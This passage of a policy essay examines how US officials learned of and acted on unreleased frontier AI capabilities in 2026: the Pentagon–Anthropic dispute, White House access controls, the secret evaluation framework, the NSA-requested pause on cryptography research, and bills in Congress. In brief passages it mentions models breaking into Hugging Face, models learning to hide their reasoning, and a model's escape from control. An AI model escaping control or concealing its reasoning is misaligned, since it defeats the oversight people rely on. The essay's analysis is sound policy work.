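The Defense Department knew Anthropic's models as a customer. It awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and by early 2026 it was running Claude on classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance even though Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

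On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

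Critics can fairly cite this dispute as a case in which officials who knew a frontier model well wanted fewer limits on it. But it involved no unreleased capability, and it was about how the military could use a model, not how fast anyone should build the next one. The dispute probably matters more because it showed companies that the government could punish a supplier for insisting on its own safety terms.

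Six weeks later the administration needed Anthropic's help to understand Mythos. O'Brien reported that David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, later complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny that followed. A company that voluntarily reports a danger can evidently expect some resentment as well as cooperation.

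### Who may use new models

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose their own early customers. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected partners through Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing software flaws, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. In June the administration restricted two Anthropic models and approved the first customers for GPT-5.6.

In July the US government broadened this control. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter. One expected future rollouts to need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws. One person said it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding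 who gets access* (2026) noted that this applied to Glasswing's and Daybreak's partner lists too. A White House official repeated to CNBC that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

There is a good security reason to control early access. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, the software's makers should have time to repair them before criminals get the same model. The June executive order had already given the government a say in which firms get early access, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, and had set the government's testing period at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Giving defenders a head start changes who gets each new model first, but it assumes that developers will keep building more capable ones.

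It also gives officials something valuable to hand out. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" program as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety. There is no public evidence that officials have traded early access for concessions such as better contract terms, but after the Pentagon dispute a developer might reasonably worry that they would.

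On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this "concerning" and concluded that the United States should impose fewer checks: "This is how you lose the AI race." He was no longer the White House's AI czar, so this was not official policy, but it is a clear example of someone close to the administration wanting to go faster after learning that a rival had nearly caught up.

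### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the June order's voluntary framework in August, and the White House showed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions outsiders still couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

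One critic quoted by the Daily Signal accepted that the government might have to classify the test that decides which models count as dangerous, because publishing it could help people cheat, but he saw no good reason to hide how the program works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, arguing that the agencies carrying it out could not claim executive privilege over it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right also wanted the text published. As the title suggests, secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules, while developers of open-source models mostly had to guess at them.

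Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and its liberal counterpart, the Center for American Progress, agreed that the program was voluntary only in name. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing regime in June, and the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar view in August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" while companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. Just Security had advised readers of the June order to focus on how it would empower the White House and industry together rather than how it would restrict industry.

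NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives a more favorable reading. It argued that the order "slams the door" on compulsory licensing but builds what a compulsory system would need, a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A later administration could attach a binding limit to that test, though so far it measures only hacking. The secrecy also works against any future agreement, because if the framework has held back a model, Chinese officials can't see that it has and so aren't reassured.

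The administration showed the same preference for control in September 2026, when it asked for American agencies to test new models before Britain's AISI does. Conner leaves open whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. A delay of a few days would matter little to Britain, but AISI has no legal power to insist on access, so a long delay could mean that it first saw a model around the time customers did. That would be a poor start for coordination, because a British government asked to support a slowdown would want evidence from its own testers.

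### The request to pause cryptography research

The strongest evidence against the critics became public in the first week of December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

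Google told the government that it had made similar but less extensive progress. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not yet cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

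It isn't certain how fully the companies complied. The joint statement announced restrictions on who could see the findings, tighter security and new safeguards to keep models from helping with attacks, but it didn't announce a pause. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had come to a near standstill in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The joint statement says both companies still test models' cryptographic skills, so they may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing to check what each new model can do.

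If Reuters is right, this was a small coordinated slowdown. Officials learned about a capability before any release and asked competing companies to stop working on it, and the companies complied without a new law or a formal order. This happened quickly, as the private discussions had begun only that summer. The NSA could hardly have made the request without knowing about the findings, which supports the view that seeing unreleased capabilities makes targeted restraint possible.

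The slowdown applied to only one use of AI, though. The companies kept training general models, and a model that is better at mathematics will usually be better at breaking codes, even if nobody intends it. This kind of pause stops people from using the ability but doesn't remove it. The companies also gave up little revenue, because they don't sell the discovery of encryption flaws as a product. A general limit on training would cost them far more.

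The NSA's motives are harder to judge because part of its job is breaking codes. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at any significant finding. It would benefit from knowing about weaknesses that others don't, so the rules could give it an advantage as well as protect the public. But the NSA publicly called for faster upgrades on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, which it would not have done if it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses.

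Critics of the pause doubt that it can work for long. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story, cites the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who argues that foreign AI companies can do the same research freely and that nobody can monopolize mathematics. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had by then been on hold for nearly two months, which would have used up about two-thirds of that lead if Chinese companies were pursuing the same work. Clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers at American companies, as the June order briefly did with Fable 5.

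Sam Altman nevertheless said the government was right to make this decision. His reason, given on a podcast quoted by The Jerusalem Post, was that encryption is unusual because the government has so much at stake in it. Officials rely on encryption to protect their own secrets, so they may have been readier to act than they would be on a danger that didn't threaten them.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be two of these. If there were others, officials have acted on what they saw more often than the public record shows, and the White House's claim that companies alone decide on releases is misleading. It is unclear whether "slows" means delaying a release or halting training, and only a halt to training would be a slowdown in the sense that matters here.

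### What officials said about slowing down

Officials who had been told about these capabilities did not call for a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had received Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June. Around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

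Bessent's reasoning assumed that China would race. He did not dispute that the technology was dangerous, but he objected to the US pausing alone. More evidence about American models would not have answered that objection, though evidence that China would stop too might have. He was also about to take part in talks with China, and a negotiator gains little by announcing in advance that his side is ready to stop.

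Trump was more dismissive at first. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, around his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he endorsed minimum guardrails and rejected strong regulation.

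Trump's tone had clearly softened, possibly because of classified briefings. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's decision to put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his AI task force. Other possible reasons for the softer tone are that Trump had since signed the White House accord and negotiated with Xi, and that the midterm elections were approaching. It isn't publicly known how much he had been told about unreleased models.

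The encryption findings were the case where knowledge led most directly to restraint, but the statement on them by Clayton, the official in charge, had a similar mix of aims. He asked companies to act responsibly and called their cooperation with the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security." *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) printed his statement alongside the companies' statement.

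Officials also had some reason to discount what companies told them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules, pointed out that technology companies often ask for one thing in public and pay lobbyists to seek the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. A warning from a company fighting audits is less persuasive than the same warning from a government laboratory.

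### How much two years can show

The record covers two years and one administration, which came to office promising to remove restrictions on AI. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Another president might have used the same knowledge differently, so the pattern is better evidence about these officials than about governments in general.

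Secrecy probably distorts the record too. Disputes over contracts and customers become public quickly because companies lose money and complain, but a quiet request to stop a research project may not. The cryptography talks stayed hidden for months, and if they had stayed hidden until January, the critics' case would now look much stronger than it is. Unreleased models may also have classified military uses that would strengthen the critics' case.

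Defenders of visibility reply that nobody has tried what they propose, so the government's record is a poor test of what early and reliable knowledge would do. Officials usually learned about a model shortly before its release, from a company that had chosen to tell them, and the information mainly concerned hacking. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the institute that surveyed the government's emergency powers, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient. Arnold wants compulsory incident reports, power to investigate, more visibility into internal deployments and a prepared government response before the next major incident.

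That reply is fair, but it could explain away almost any result, since a government's knowledge is never complete. A better test is whether officials who learned earlier acted earlier. Three cases from 2026 fit that pattern. Officials learned of Fable 5's weak safeguards too late to do anything but withdraw it. They had enough notice of GPT-5.6 to delay it. They heard about the encryption findings while the models were still unreleased, and asked companies to stop the research itself.

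Which capability the government saw seems to have mattered at least as much as when it saw it. After learning in April how well Mythos could hack, the administration spent months controlling who could use such models, but there is no public sign that it asked anyone to stop training better ones. The capability most relevant to a general slowdown is AI research. Two days before Bessent said the country couldn't pause, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern." But he was responding to a week of company announcements, and no government test of AI's ability to do AI research has been made public.

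## Who receives the information and what it obliges them to do

In 2025 and 2026, most of what the US government learned about unreleased models went to the White House, the Commerce Department and the security agencies, and no law specified what they had to do with it. Other recipients, or the same ones under stricter rules, might have used it differently. Each possible recipient has its own powers and reasons to use them.

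| Recipient | What it can do | What it wants | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive and its security agencies | Restrict a model within hours; buy, fund or use it | National advantage, better tools, protection from attack | Little to the public, though foreign spies target these agencies |
| A civilian regulator | Demand documents, run tests, require corrections | Safety and a good reputation; sometimes success for national industry | Trade secrets, if staff later join a competitor |
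| Legislators | Pass laws, hold hearings, set budgets | Reelection and influence | Much of it, because hearings are usually public |
| Embedded assessors | Investigate in depth, warn and publish | A name for independence, but also continued access | Research methods, through staff or reports |
| The public and rival states | Vote, protest and check claims; copy methods | Safety for some, catching up for others | Everything |

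### Officials and legislators

Security agencies can act fastest, but they also want to use what they regulate. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and the Pentagon disputes the limits on models it buys. A civilian regulator has fewer such conflicts. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office still depends on companies' own definitions and can't see decisions such as when a company stopped testing and why. It proposes a public list of such choices, which companies could make as they liked but would have to disclose.

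A civilian tester can still be drawn into the race, however. CAISI is a civilian body, and the commerce secretary used its tests of DeepSeek to promote American AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing its staff inside frontier companies. They also want it to advise on export controls, so the people measuring a model's danger would help decide how to keep it from China.

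Legislators can't stop a model quickly, but they can give someone else the power to do so. So far they have mostly reacted to events that became public. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to a bill already before the House (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A secret briefing would have been less useful to him, because he couldn't have told voters or most of his colleagues why the rules were needed.

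### Kokotajlo's case against a small circle

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that it is dangerous for company leaders and a few people in the executive branch to be the only ones who know about unreleased capabilities. He expects a company could keep extremely capable AI secret for some months. A few dozen people would then have to use a still immature science of alignment to judge whether they could trust the AI, and they would have strong motives to believe they hadn't taken a huge risk.

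Telling the White House would do little to correct their mistakes. The president can't personally evaluate a company's safety argument, and might avoid consulting outside experts for fear of leaks. The White House could even help the company discredit a whistleblower. Kokotajlo also worries about power, because the same small group would control the world's most capable AI systems.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their internal capability results and safety arguments, and to let employees describe how the company uses its models. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. He accepts that this could help competitors, but thinks people exaggerate how much. China would probably learn the main facts by spying, and a safety argument doesn't help anyone build a model faster.

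Critics reply that American companies are worse at spying than governments, so competitors would still learn a good deal from disclosure. Access would also let them train their own models on the leader's outputs. Misuse is another concern, since a monitor can't easily tell a safety researcher's alarming request from a criminal's. Companies have been reluctant to share helpful-only models even with academics. Defenders of the idea would limit how much each researcher could use a model and have people check a sample of the conversations.

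The disagreement about competition is over what a leading company would do with its lead. Helping its rivals catch up does more harm if the company would have spent the extra months on safety, but the public loses little if it would have raced anyway. Defenders of disclosure also suspect that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what each company has, in which case the public would learn more from disclosure than competitors would.

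Washington's handling of AI in 2026 looked much like Kokotajlo's small circle, with an unpublished testing framework and months of private talks about encryption. A wider audience might have objected when officials began choosing companies' customers. But public knowledge can also encourage racing. When Moonshot publicly demonstrated how good Kimi K3 was, David Sacks wanted fewer checks on American companies.

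### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. They are a compromise between secrecy and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR staff now had this access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

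OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. It named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An earlier METR project shows how much such conditions can matter. A METR employee who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence described preparing a report on the risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta would lose control of their AI. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information. When the group could talk to others, those people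 raised considerations it had missed. In METR's first embedded exercise, one employee had to hide its progress from his manager for three weeks.

This confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also leaves the information with a small circle inside the evaluator, like the one Kokotajlo describes. Assessors have better incentives than company executives because they have no model to sell, but they need the company's permission to work. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observes that METR, Apollo and Transluce depend on whatever access they can negotiate. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wrote that he wants the law to require independent monitors at every company. Companies could then no longer invite only the assessors they like.

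Assessors might have improved the decision on Fable 5. If METR's staff had already been working inside Anthropic in June and had been free to talk to Commerce, they could have told officials within hours whether weaker models found the same software flaws. They would not have affected the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which was about contract terms that both sides understood.

### Total research transparency

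The AI Futures Project proposes a much more radical design in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The central idea is "total research transparency". Everyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, model designs and the curves showing how performance improves with scale. Anyone could also run any experiment that those researchers can run. Model weights would remain inaccessible, even to the researchers, and customers' data would remain private.

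Total transparency would make many rules much easier to verify. For example, several companies have promised not to put too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, since that could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Some have then trained on the reasoning by accident. Outsiders now learn of this only if the company tells them, but with access to the training code they could check for themselves. Planned Obsolescence adds that rules could be less detailed, because competitors' researchers would see when a company broke the spirit of a rule, and they have the knowledge and the motive to complain.

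Secret research should also become less rewarding. A hidden team would be competing with the pooled work of every open laboratory, and a company couldn't use a secret discovery in its main models without revealing it in the training code. Gan's model of three companies supports this, since immediate publication removed the advantage of hurrying. But a hidden team could read everything the others published while contributing nothing, so it would never fall far behind. Limits on chips would have to stop it from overtaking them.

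The main objection is that publication spreads dangerous methods. In a discussion of the scenario, one critic warned that researchers might find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centers useless. Under his proposal, which is nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's, American and Chinese officials would work permanently inside each other's AI companies, only researchers with security clearances could learn advanced methods, and passing those methods on would be a serious crime.

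Another participant objected to this alternative because, if only the two governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Keeping it between the governments would deny it to small groups but leave it with the two parties best able to cheat on the agreement. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them and someone could reduce the drawbacks.

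How safe publication is depends largely on how often important ideas work without many chips. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make publication fairly safe as long as governments controlled the chips. Scher estimated that developers could have found about half of the innovations in two leading models on fewer than eight H100s, which is less reassuring. The two figures measure different things, and neither rules out a rare breakthrough that would need very little hardware.

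Total transparency would prevent more competitive uses of information than any other design, because a government can't gain a private advantage from something everybody knows. Governments are unlikely to accept it for the same reason. The METR employee, who likes the idea, concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead. She expects the world to end up with something more limited, based on outside auditing.

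### Rules that tie knowledge to action

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the 20, published the letter, which Kokotajlo and Alex Bores signed as individuals. The signatories wanted the government to set the standards and independent auditors to examine models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. They relied mostly on that summer's incidents, which show that serious failures happened under voluntary disclosure but not that standards would have prevented them. Gan's finding that monitoring alone leaves companies just as eager to hurry supports the letter more directly.

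One way to bind officials is to set thresholds before anyone crosses them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Agreeing on these early is attractive because officials would choose the limit without knowing which company would reach it first or how large an advantage they would be giving up.

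A threshold still needs a definite consequence. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write "if-then" commitments and to set a level of unacceptable risk from automated AI research. If that level were crossed, officials would *consider* moving researchers and compute toward safety and wider use of existing AI, but an official who preferred to race could decide against it.

A duty to notify prevents people who find a danger from keeping quiet about it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that includes such a duty. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could therefore wait until after the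 assessment ended to report it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is more relevant to concerns about a slowdown because it would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up AI research.

Anthropic's draft also shows how a threshold can restrain the government instead of the company. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised a revision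 after the criticism. Such a threshold would probably have prevented the order against Fable 5, because the evidence was so weak. It would also have prevented officials from acting on a worrying trend before the danger was imminent.

Separating the agency that tests a model from the one that buys it addresses conflicts of interest in purchasing more directly. An agency that wants a model for its own use has a reason to play down its dangers, or to use them as leverage in a negotiation. But the security agencies employ many of the people who understand hacking and weapons best, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that these agencies help set the hazard levels. A law could let them contribute expertise while keeping test results from the officials who negotiate contracts.

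All these rules depend on somebody being able to measure the danger. A markup of OpenAI's federal blueprint, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the blueprint's audits and conditions for government purchases rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner's commentary makes the same point about testing in general, and concludes that the government should license private verifiers to draw money and talent into the field. A binding standard based on a bad test could be worse than none, because a company could get official confirmation that an unsafe model was safe.

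### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Senator Schiff announced it on December 3 | Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bipartisan July bill |
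| Internal models | Government tests them before the company uses them | Approval comes before release | July version: confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Evaluators | Government staff inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Power to block | Commerce can stop a release and issue emergency halts | No release without approval | July version: Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |

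The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government both visibility and the power to slow development. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be useful even while capability tests remain poor. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

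Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, though the emergency powers would apply almost immediately. The AI Futures Project estimates that development at full speed would also take 18 months, so the limits on growth could take effect after the period when they would matter most.

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approval of new models into a licensing system. If approval is needed only for release, companies would still have a reason to use a powerful model internally for longer. Under the emergency powers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could also restrict development or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*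 called that version a visibility bill backed by strong enforcement powers. The revised version sets no binding safety standards, so a company could disclose a worrying but not imminent risk and carry on.

Officials with the power to block also need staff who can help them use it well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticized the July bill for providing so little for the office that would carry it out. If that office were weak, officials might again act without enough expert help, as they did when they issued the Fable 5 order.

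A written finding would have been an improvement in June. Commerce's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger, and a requirement to state them might have made officials check whether other models could do the same thing. Licensing under published standards would also have given OpenAI grounds to object when the White House approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one, although officials would still have controlled when the model came out.

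The bills would have changed less about purchasing and competition. Their main provisions would not have stopped the Pentagon from threatening a supplier over its contract, or Lutnick from using CAISI's published results to sell American AI. Preventing such actions would take separate rules on procurement and on how agencies may use what their testers learn.

Strict separation could also slow the government's response. The NSA apparently persuaded three companies to pause their research on breaking encryption because it understood the findings and had its own secrets to protect. A civilian regulator that received the findings first might have taken longer to understand them.
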